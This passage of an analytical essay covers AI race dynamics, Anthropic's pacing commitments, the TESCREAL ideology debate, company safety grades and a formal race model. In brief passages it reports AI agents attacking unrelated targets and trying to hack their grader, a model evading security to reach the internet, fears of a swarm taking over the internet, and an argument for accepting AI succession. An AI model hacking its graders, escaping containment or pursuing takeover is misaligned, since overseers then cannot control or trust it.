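At first Anthropic tried not to speed up the field. It trained the first version of Claude, its language model, in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. In a March 2023 statement of its views, it explained that it had used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and that it did not want to speed up progress. This was a real sacrifice, because Anthropic might have had the first popular chatbot. But it delayed the race very little, because ChatGPT set it off within months.

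In an early interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Amodei said "I think we shouldn't be racing ahead" or trying to build models much bigger than other organisations'. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and claimed that it was better than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In the LessWrong post *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) recalls that the release confused readers of the site because it seemed to contradict the interview.

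Claude 3 is a weak example of a broken promise, because it came a year after GPT-4 and Amodei had been talking about size and haste, not promising to stay behind. In the same interview he said that safety work needed models reasonably close to the state of the art. Whatever he meant then, Anthropic wanted to avoid racing ahead and has become the leader, so this defence no longer applies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

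Commercial success made this possible. Anthropic's revenue is a reported $70 billion a year, according to the profile. That shows a company with a reputation for safety can sell its products, but customers may have bought them because they wanted the most capable model, not because of safety.

### What the rivals copied, and what Anthropic dropped

The best evidence for the race to the top is the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in September 2023. It tied each level of capability to safety measures and committed the company to pause training if those measures were not ready. OpenAI and DeepMind published similar frameworks within nine months. In a statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic called its policy the first of its kind and noted that more than 16 companies had since committed to safety and security plans. Anthropic cannot take all the credit, because METR had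 been promoting such policies and governments asked companies to adopt them before an earlier summit in Seoul.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the most demanding part of the policy, its promise to pause even if other developers did not. Rivals had adopted similar written policies, but not enough of them had made a binding promise to stop, and Anthropic did not want to be the only one. It argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. According to *Time*, the new version committed Anthropic to delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

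The argument for the change is reasonable, because a pause by a company in third place might achieve little. But the change still weakens the race to the top, in which a company is supposed to set an example that its rivals follow. If it drops a practice because its rivals have not adopted it, it is following them instead.

Anthropic did keep one position that year even though it lost government business as a result. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to the profile, some investors complained that Amodei would not listen to experienced advisers about the dispute. OpenAI quickly signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said had similar limits. The refusal is good evidence that Amodei will give up money for a principle, but it concerned how customers use AI, not how fast Anthropic develops it.

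### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown.

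The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Most of them risked little by signing, since senior people at their own companies had signed too, and they were asking for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown. But they know the industry from inside, and the fact that so many of them name competition as the obstacle to slowing down is better evidence of what determines how fast AI is developed than any founder's account of his own motives.

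### The September essay

In September, Amodei went further and supported slowing down. He wrote that this would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but two things had changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

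He proposed a plan in three steps:

- Embedded evaluators. Each leading company gives outside experts roughly the same access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this at once, whatever the others did.
- Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
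- Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways of checking compliance.

He did not propose a halt, but he thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

Altman and Musk responded favourably, and Hassabis did so more cautiously. The White House pushed back, and critics in Beijing called the essay fearmongering, according to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. Support was easy to give at that stage. Two months later, Leicht (2026) observed in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody had settled what pacing would mean, and that it is much easier to favour the idea than to defend one of the flawed ways of doing it.

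Within about two weeks of the essay, rahulxyz complained that the companies were still releasing better models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These releases are weaker evidence than he thinks, because the companies must have trained the models before or around the time of the essay, and Amodei had said that pacing did not mean stopping technical progress. A company's decisions about its next training run are a better test of whether it is slowing down.

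### Are the warnings sincere?

Some critics think the warnings are a form of marketing, or a way to get rules that only large companies can satisfy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Anthropic asked everyone to slow down, it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. It would benefit from a slowdown that preserved its lead.

The writer Scott Alexander replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that the warnings are older than the companies. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he debated the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others, and the record is 62 pages long. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped to get developers to cooperate. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work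 with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

Alexander also cites experts who have no AI products to sell. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Others risked or gave up money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

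This evidence is enough to reject the claim that AI companies invented the danger to raise their share prices. Amodei's record before he founded Anthropic is especially strong evidence, because he had no company to promote. According to the profile, at OpenAI he wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed out printed copies. Before GPT-3's training began, his safety team feared that the model might reach AGI, which helped delay Microsoft's first billion dollars by several months. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, adds that everyone he knows who signed the July statement is sincere.

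But sincere people can still act against their warnings, and this is the stronger part of rahulxyz's complaint. He thinks the heads of the leading companies have done almost nothing resembling a slowdown since they signed the 2023 statement about extinction. He concludes that people should ignore whatever the companies say about risk, which goes too far, because the independent experts are saying much the same thing. It would be more sensible to take the warnings seriously and doubt that the people giving them will slow down voluntarily.

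Ben Goertzel, who disputed Yudkowsky's "Scary Idea" in 2010, offers an explanation for the gap between words and conduct. He argues that evolution left people with both selfish and public-spirited motives, that life in large societies makes them hide the conflict, and that they then tell themselves they are handling it better than they are. On this view Amodei can be honestly worried and still mistaken about why he keeps building. Goertzel admits that grandiosity and self-protection have affected him too. (As an AGI developer himself, he has a stake in who gets to build it.)

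This theory is hard to test because it fits almost anything Amodei might do. If he stops short of a real slowdown, he may be deceiving himself, or he may be right that stopping alone would only give the lead to someone worse. His response to a law that bound every company equally would help show which explanation is right. He would welcome the law and obey it if only competition had held him back, but he would probably find new reasons for an exception if he had been deceiving himself.

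### What Anthropic has carried out

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters less than a week earlier, on the day its shares began trading. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory.

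Amodei published the second part of his essay on November 30. He asked Congress for a law that would, among other things, make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. He also listed the steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The table shows how far each step had progressed by early December.

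| Commitment | Progress |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Carried out in October, with limits on what they can publish |
| Moving staff to safety and security | Dozens moved, and more than 100 others on the way |
| Delaying the start of the next model's training | From November to January at the earliest |
| No general release of new frontier models until protections against misuse improve | In force |
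| A 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | Adopted, but too recent to judge |
| Limits agreed among democratic countries | No binding agreement |
| Agreements with China | An incident hotline, but no agreement on pace |

The evaluators are the easiest of these to check. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In its first report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. Withholding that information makes sense for both safety and commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

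Before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. He is right about the authority, since METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a training run. Still, a developer that planned to break its promises would have little reason to bring in people whose job is to notice when it does. The practice has also begun to spread. Anthropic and other companies promised in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators, although this was due to the government as well as to Anthropic's example.

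Amodei called the six-week training delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports. It is much less substantial as a safety measure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continues. The waiting periods do better, if companies keep to them throughout the acceleration:

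| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from one group's model, with wide ranges around them. If they are roughly right, a company can give up much of its lead and give the world only a few more days. The training delay would then be better evidence that Amodei is sincere than that risk has fallen. It is also unclear whether Anthropic sacrificed anything, since its shares rose by 7% or 8% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or thought that a reputation for safety would increase profits.

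The rivals' response was mixed. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security measures to reach the internet, and on November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). But on November 29, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities.

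### Whether to stop alone

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone but has adopted only 14 for Anthropic. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström calculates that if six more generations of Claude lead to an AI that nobody can stop, waiting 14 days for each gains humanity 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whether or not its competitors do the same. He wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a position Mowshowitz also defends and Alexander opposes.

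If one developer stops alone, its rivals may go on hurrying, so stopping doesn't necessarily undo the effect of entering the race. In the invented case from the beginning, a careful newcomer and its hurried rivals produced a total risk of 31%. If the newcomer stops and the rivals carry on at the same speed, the total rises to 40%. Stopping lowers the total only if the shock of it brings the rivals' risk below 31%, for instance by persuading a government to act.

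That result depends on the newcomer's own risk being only 10%. If its risk is 40%, the same as its rivals', the total is 40% whether or not it stops, and any alarm it raises by stopping is a gain. Amodei's case for continuing therefore depends on Anthropic being much safer than its competitors, not just on its founders being more worried. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but by this argument it should also consider stopping if it found it was no safer than its rivals.

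## Is transhumanist ideology driving the race? The claim and the companies that do not fit it

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic often distrusted one another, but moved in the same small circle and took money from some of the same investors. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the beliefs of that circle explain why companies are trying to build AGI at all. They call these beliefs TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper, they trace the goal of building AGI to twentieth-century British and American eugenics.

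Extropians and cosmists are transhumanists who look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect people to create superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalists, in this sense, are members of the community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

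Gebru and Torres combine four claims:

- The same people founded and funded both these movements and the AGI companies.
- The movements share a goal, a technological utopia that AGI would bring about.
- They descend from eugenics and have kept some of its attitudes.
- Their ideas cause companies to pursue AGI.

Only the causal claim bears directly on whether powerful AI arrives before it is safe, and it has a weaker and a stronger version. Torres writes in *TESCREAL* that the AGI race emerged out of the movement. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the 2024 paper, quotes the stronger version, that these ideologies "drive the AGI race", even though not everyone in the race holds them. This version is stronger because a movement could have started the race without driving it now.

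### The people and the money

The claim about people and money is the easiest to check, and it is largely right for the early years. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1.6 million and also backed DeepMind. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, $500 million of it from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later imprisoned for fraud. The name "artificial general intelligence" also comes from this circle. Shane Legg suggested it to Ben Goertzel, who used it for a book and later wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*.

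Some of the links are weaker than they look. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres defines a TESCREAList as anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies. But Torres also calls three of these variations of transhumanism, so someone with one belief can easily count as holding four. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy under xAI, although the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director advises xAI. The nonprofit also organised the 2023 statement on extinction.

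Later backers also spent far more. Microsoft put more than 400 times as much into OpenAI as Open Philanthropy did, and Google paid roughly 300 times as much for DeepMind as Thiel's fund had invested. The early money may still have mattered more per dollar, because hardly anyone else would have given it. That is evidence that the movement helped start the race, but not much evidence about who keeps it going.

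### Shared hopes and opposite advice

Torres describes a utopia of abundance, immortality and trillions of people living among the stars, and calls superintelligent AGI the most straightforward way to reach it. The same movements also produced the best-known warnings that AGI could kill everyone. Gebru and Torres call the utopia and the apocalypse "two sides of the same coin", since people have used both as reasons to build AGI. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on their paper, adds that fear of an apocalypse has encouraged members of the movement to develop AGI first. This describes OpenAI's founding well, and much of Anthropic's.

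The claim that transhumanist ideology drives the race does not fit everyone. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, points out that Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Brennan accepts that the two share several assumptions, including that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. But these assumptions do not explain why one wants a pause and the other opposes delay, just as Republicans' and Democrats' shared belief in elections does not explain a tax cut.

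According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres and Yudkowsky disagree about transhumanism and about how much future people matter, but both want the research to stop. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of what AI executives say, likewise finds that longtermism can lead people either to criticise the pursuit of AGI or to call it necessary for humanity's future.

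The ideology could still lead people to build AGI even though believers disagree about whether to build it, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. Suppose that 20 of every 100 technically able believers try to build AGI and five campaign against it, while only two of every 100 similar people outside the movement try to build it. The ideology would then make people ten times more likely to try. Testing this would require counting how many comparable people outside the movement try to build AGI, which neither Gebru and Torres nor Brennan does.

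Another, simpler explanation is the belief that continued AI development will inevitably have a profound effect on society. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher, 2025) calls people who hold this belief "transformationalists" and argues that the belief creates pressure to be first. A banker or a general could hold it without caring about immortality or space. Transhumanists usually hold it too, so the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI can't show which belief mattered. Developers with no transhumanist background are more useful for separating the two.

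### The link to eugenics

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, who promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres argue that a second wave of eugenics began in the 1990s, when genetic technology made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation. They think the old attitudes survived. Their evidence includes the movement's preoccupation with IQ and racist messages on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, including one by Bostrom, who has since apologised for it.

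Transhumanists reply that they want people to choose enhancement for themselves, whereas eugenicists forced sterilisation on their victims. Gebru and Torres doubt that the difference is this clear. Even if they are right about the history, that would not show that eugenics causes people to build AGI. Galton also developed correlation and regression, and statisticians use both without sharing his views on breeding.

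In the part of the movement closest to eugenics, people such as Benson-Tilsen hope that genetic enhancement would make AGI safer or less urgent. Critics can reasonably object to that project, but it competes with the race to AGI rather than driving it.

The history may matter more for which harms a developer notices. *Whose Safety?* argues that the humanity these movements want to save does not really include Black and marginalised people. If so, a company could work hard to prevent extinction and neglect the people its products are hurting now. Such harms are real whether or not ideology explains the race. Time reported in 2023, for example, that workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters.

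### When the successor need not be human

A few people would accept AI replacing humanity altogether. The best known is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, the method of training AI by reward that DeepMind used for AlphaGo. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he argued that people should prepare for AI to take over from them and should not resist it. He gave four steps in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

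1. Nobody governs the world as a whole, so humanity has no single view of what should happen.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either by AI or by enhanced humans. He suggests that people can think of the new beings as their offspring and feel proud, or as strangers and feel horrified. The steps of his argument are fairly plausible as a forecast, although the first only makes succession harder to prevent. They do not show that succession would be good. The lack of a world government has also made war hard to prevent, but few people conclude that they should welcome war.

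Others have held similar views. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" in 1988, and Larry Page argued much the same in his quarrel with Musk, if Musk's account is accurate. The founders of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, wrote in 2022 that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Most transhumanists, however, hope to live long enough to enjoy the future themselves, and would lose that chance if AI replaced them.

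A developer who welcomes a successor will accept more risk. Let a launch that goes well for humans be worth 1, and one that destroys everything of value be worth 0. Let *v* be the value of not launching, and *s* the value of a future in which AI has replaced people. If *P* is the chance of replacement, launching looks better when

(1 − *P*) + *Ps* > *v*

so *P* must be below (1 − *v*)/(1 − *s*). Suppose *v* is 0.8. A developer who sees no value in the successors will launch only if the risk is below 20%. One who values their future at 0.6 will accept up to 50%, and one who values it above 0.8 will accept any risk at all. Safety research also seems less useful to such a developer. At *s* = 0.6, preventing a replacement is worth only 40% as much as it is to someone who sees no value in the successors.

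This would be the most dangerous motive a developer could have, because more evidence of danger might not make the developer stop. It also depends on a guess about whether the AIs would have experiences that matter or would only be very capable. Fortunately, none of the people who run the leading developers is known for defending the view. Sutton helped lead a DeepMind office in Canada until 2023 and then joined Keen Technologies, a small company that wants to build AGI. Page matters more because he and Sergey Brin together control most of the votes at Google's parent company, but he rarely speaks in public. Musk has predicted that in the long run AI will be in charge, "not humans", but he has spent more than a decade warning about that outcome.

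### Four companies that came later

The stronger causal claim is easier to test on companies that took up AGI after the movement had produced DeepMind and OpenAI. If ideology still drives the race, the leaders of these later companies should have some connection to it. The table covers three well-known cases, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, and adds Alibaba because the 2020 survey looked for an AGI project there and found none.

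| Developer | When it adopted the goal | Reason its leader gave | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Musk registered it in March 2023 and announced it in July | To understand the universe, and to build a safer AI than others would | ChatGPT had reached 100 million users, and Microsoft had made a new investment in OpenAI |
| DeepSeek | April to July 2023 | Curiosity about intelligence | OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Chinese companies were hurrying to launch their own chatbots |
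| Meta | January 2024 for AGI, summer 2025 for superintelligence | Better products and recruitment, then "personal superintelligence" for everyone | Rivals were competing for researchers, and in 2025 Meta's Llama 4 had disappointed users |
| Alibaba | February 2025 for AGI, September 2025 for superintelligence | A chance to lead what could be the world's largest industry | DeepSeek had released its R1 model a month before |

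Musk fits the ideological explanation best. Torres notes that he called a book on longtermism by the philosopher William MacAskill "a close match for my philosophy". In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking developers to pause for six months. He had registered xAI about two weeks earlier, though Globaia dates its founding to three months after the letter. When he announced the company in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. His plan for safety was to make the AI as curious as possible, because he thought it would then find humanity more interesting than a world without people. This is close to Yudkowsky's belief in 1997 that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be good without anyone making it so. Rivalry explains the timing of xAI's founding at least as well as longtermism does, because Musk had held his philosophy for years and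 OpenAI had only just succeeded without him.

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips before ChatGPT came out. In a 2023 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang said that curiosity was behind the project and that it would be hard to find a commercial reason for it, because basic research earns so little. A year later he added that China ought to contribute new ideas instead of only applying other people's. Neither motive requires transhumanist beliefs. The early chip purchase suggests that Liang's curiosity was real, but he opened a company devoted to AGI only after OpenAI had shown what such a company could do.

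The 2017 and 2020 lists of AGI projects included Meta's small CommAI project, but Mark Zuckerberg made AGI a goal of the whole company only in January 2024. He told The Verge that to make the products Meta wanted, "we need to build for general intelligence". He thought it important to say so publicly because many of the best researchers prefer ambitious problems. In 2025, after Llama 4 was poorly received, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence laboratory. That September, Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of moving too slowly was greater.

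In 2016 Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised $3 billion towards curing, preventing or managing all diseases by the end of the century, a hope many transhumanists share. He had both the hope and the money for more than seven years before he committed Meta to AGI. In that time, competition over products and staff changed much more than his wish to cure disease did.

Alibaba is the clearest case against the strong claim, because its chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave an almost purely commercial reason for pursuing AGI. In February 2025 he told investors that AGI was now the company's primary objective. He argued that it could influence or replace work worth about half of the world's economic output, which would probably make AI the largest industry. A few days later Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, then about $53 billion, on computing over three years. Wu's statement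 came a month after a much smaller Chinese competitor had startled the industry.

The four companies closely followed particular successes by competitors, and few of their leaders talked about ending death or settling space. This is better evidence of their motives than the fact that all four came after ChatGPT, since they are in the table because they came late. Profit or rivalry was enough to bring Meta and Alibaba into the race, and curiosity may have been enough for DeepSeek.

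Gebru and Torres could answer that these companies took over a goal that the believers had set. This explains the origins of the race well. Wu could not have named AGI as Alibaba's objective if nobody had made the idea respectable, and the history of language models suggests that groups wanting AGI brought the models forward by perhaps two years. But the answer also implies that companies can now pursue AGI without the ideology, so Alibaba and Meta would still have their reasons to continue if every transhumanist left the industry.

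The same companies are relevant to another of Gebru and Torres's arguments, that AGI is unsafe by design. They argue that engineers test a machine against its intended job, so nobody can write a complete test for a system meant to do everything. Their example is Galactica, a Meta model that could supposedly summarise papers and solve mathematical problems, among many other tasks. Meta withdrew the public demonstration in November 2022 after three days, because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. The argument is sound up to a point, but developers can still test a general system for particular dangers, such as skill at cyberattacks. Meta also released Galactica more than a year before Zuckerberg made AGI the company's goal. General-purpose systems appeal to companies because one product can serve many customers, so commercial motives also lead to systems that nobody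 can fully test.

### Who warns of extinction

The heads of large technology companies have mostly played down the risk of extinction, while the heads of specialised AI companies have more often warned of it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives many examples. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Google's Sundar Pichai said at a 2025 summit that the biggest risk could be missing out. At Meta, Zuckerberg called AI deception a longer-term theoretical risk, and the company's president of global affairs compared the wider discussion to a moral panic. Alibaba's leaders rarely mention the subject.

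Both groups have exceptions. Arthur Mensch, who heads the French AI company Mistral, calls warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" and the pursuit of AGI a "pseudo-religious" endeavour. Pichai told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that the underlying risk was pretty high, though he trusted humanity to deal with it. Meta has also begun to take catastrophic risks more seriously since Wang and other new leaders arrived.

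The pattern probably reflects who chose to work on AGI before it paid. Someone who believed in 2010 or 2015 that AI would become extremely powerful had a reason to found an AGI company and a reason to be afraid, so the same belief produced both the early builders and the warnings. The head of an established business could wait until customers wanted AI, and then think of it mainly as a product. The large companies' calm is not reassuring, because it may show only that their leaders have thought about the danger for less time. They also have a reason to sound calm, since an alarmed government could regulate their existing businesses.

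### Do better motives bring better grades?

If idealistic founders take more care, their companies should do better in an outside assessment of safety. The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads, published its latest grades in July 2026. Its staff collected public evidence up to June 3 and sent the companies a survey. The index has 37 indicators in six areas:

- Risk assessment
- Current harms
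- Safety frameworks
- Existential safety, meaning plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities
- Governance
- Information sharing

Seven outside experts graded the areas closest to their own fields and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. An F counts as 0, a C as 2, an A as 4 and an A+ as 4.3.

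| Company | Main reason its leaders give for the work | Overall score | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Curing disease, and keeping AI out of worse hands | 2.66 (C+) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | Making AGI benefit everyone | 2.28 (C) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Scientific discovery | 2.01 (C) | C | D |
| Meta | Products and "personal superintelligence" | 1.32 (D+) | D- | F |
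| Z.ai | Teaching machines to think like people | 0.88 (D-) | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Leading a very large new industry | 0.87 (D-) | C- | F |
| xAI | Understanding the universe, and a safer AI | 0.65 (F) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Curiosity | 0.47 (F) | D- | F |
| Mistral | Useful AI under European control; rejects AGI as a goal | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

The three companies whose founders had idealistic or scientific aims and took the danger seriously from the start have the three highest scores. They average 2.3, against about 0.75 for the other six. If the scores had nothing to do with motive, three companies named in advance would have a 1 in 84 chance of taking the top three places. But nobody named these three in advance, and xAI arguably belongs with them, since Musk has warned about AI for longer than Altman or Amodei has run a company and he presented xAI as a safer alternative. With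 xAI included, the group's average falls to 1.9.

Comparing companies within one country removes some of the other differences, and the results are mixed. Among the American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI score higher than Meta, as the theory predicts, but Meta scores twice as high as xAI. In China, Alibaba's openly commercial project scores higher than DeepSeek, whose founder said he was motivated mainly by curiosity. Mistral, whose head rejects the whole idea of AGI, came last. It fits neither Gebru and Torres's account nor the hope that a company without the ideologies they describe would be safer.

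Size and age could explain much of the rest. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind have had more time and money to build safety teams than xAI or DeepSeek. Meta is as rich as any of them but took up catastrophic risk late. In China, the government sets many of the rules and companies make fewer voluntary promises. The institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese law to allow for this, but Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still lost marks for not publishing their own safety frameworks.

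Openness also raises a company's score on the index. The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. A company that wants to be seen as careful will disclose more, whatever its deeper motives.

Some of the link between warnings and grades comes from how the institute designed the index. One indicator is whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risk, and another is whether the company endorsed the institute's own 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. Gebru and Torres count the institute as part of the TESCREAL bundle, so they might expect it to favour companies that share its concerns. The grades for current harms are a partial check, because they depend more on how the models behave and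 what has happened to users. The top three companies still lead on those grades, averaging 2.2 against 0.8 for the others, but Alibaba and Z.ai are only a third of a grade behind OpenAI and DeepMind.

Motives therefore probably have some effect on how careful companies are, but the evidence from nine companies is too weak to say how much. None of the nine scored above a D+ for existential safety, and Z.ai got an F even though its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the institute's statement. The experts found no company with a credible plan for controlling the systems it is building.

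A leader's motives may not even determine the company's political activity. The experts saw a gap between Hassabis's public statements and Google's lobbying. A trade group that Google belongs to opposed an Illinois safety law that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. OpenAI was also inconsistent, since Greg Brockman co-founded a political group that has raised more than $125 million, partly to fight requirements for safety testing before release.

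Idealistic and commercial companies have become most alike in their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to do so. DeepMind wrote in the first version of its safety framework that it "would put on hold" further work if a model became dangerous before protections were ready. In the second version, its response "may involve" a pause, and the third contains no such commitment. OpenAI now says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. For models at its most dangerous level, Meta replaced an instruction to stop with one to "Develop with Mitigations".

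## Race models: how much motives matter once there are rivals

Competition may push developers towards the same behaviour whatever they want, as their weakened promises to pause suggest. The companies' history can't show whether this is true, because no two companies differ only in their motives. In a mathematical model, a researcher can change the motives and keep everything else the same, though the model leaves out a great deal.

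### Motive as a single number

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

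Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. Greed, ideology and fear of a rival all enter the model through *e*.

Suppose that there are two teams, that they know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s* and the laggard lets it win, the laggard can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To win instead, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then roughly what it can expect. It will accept second place only if

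*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. If the leader were any safer, the laggard would overtake it. The leader therefore chooses Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1, which is the result in the paper. For a lead of 0.2:

| Enmity | Value of a rival's safe success | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 60% of one's own | 0.5 | 50% |
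| 0.2 | 80% of one's own | 1 | None |

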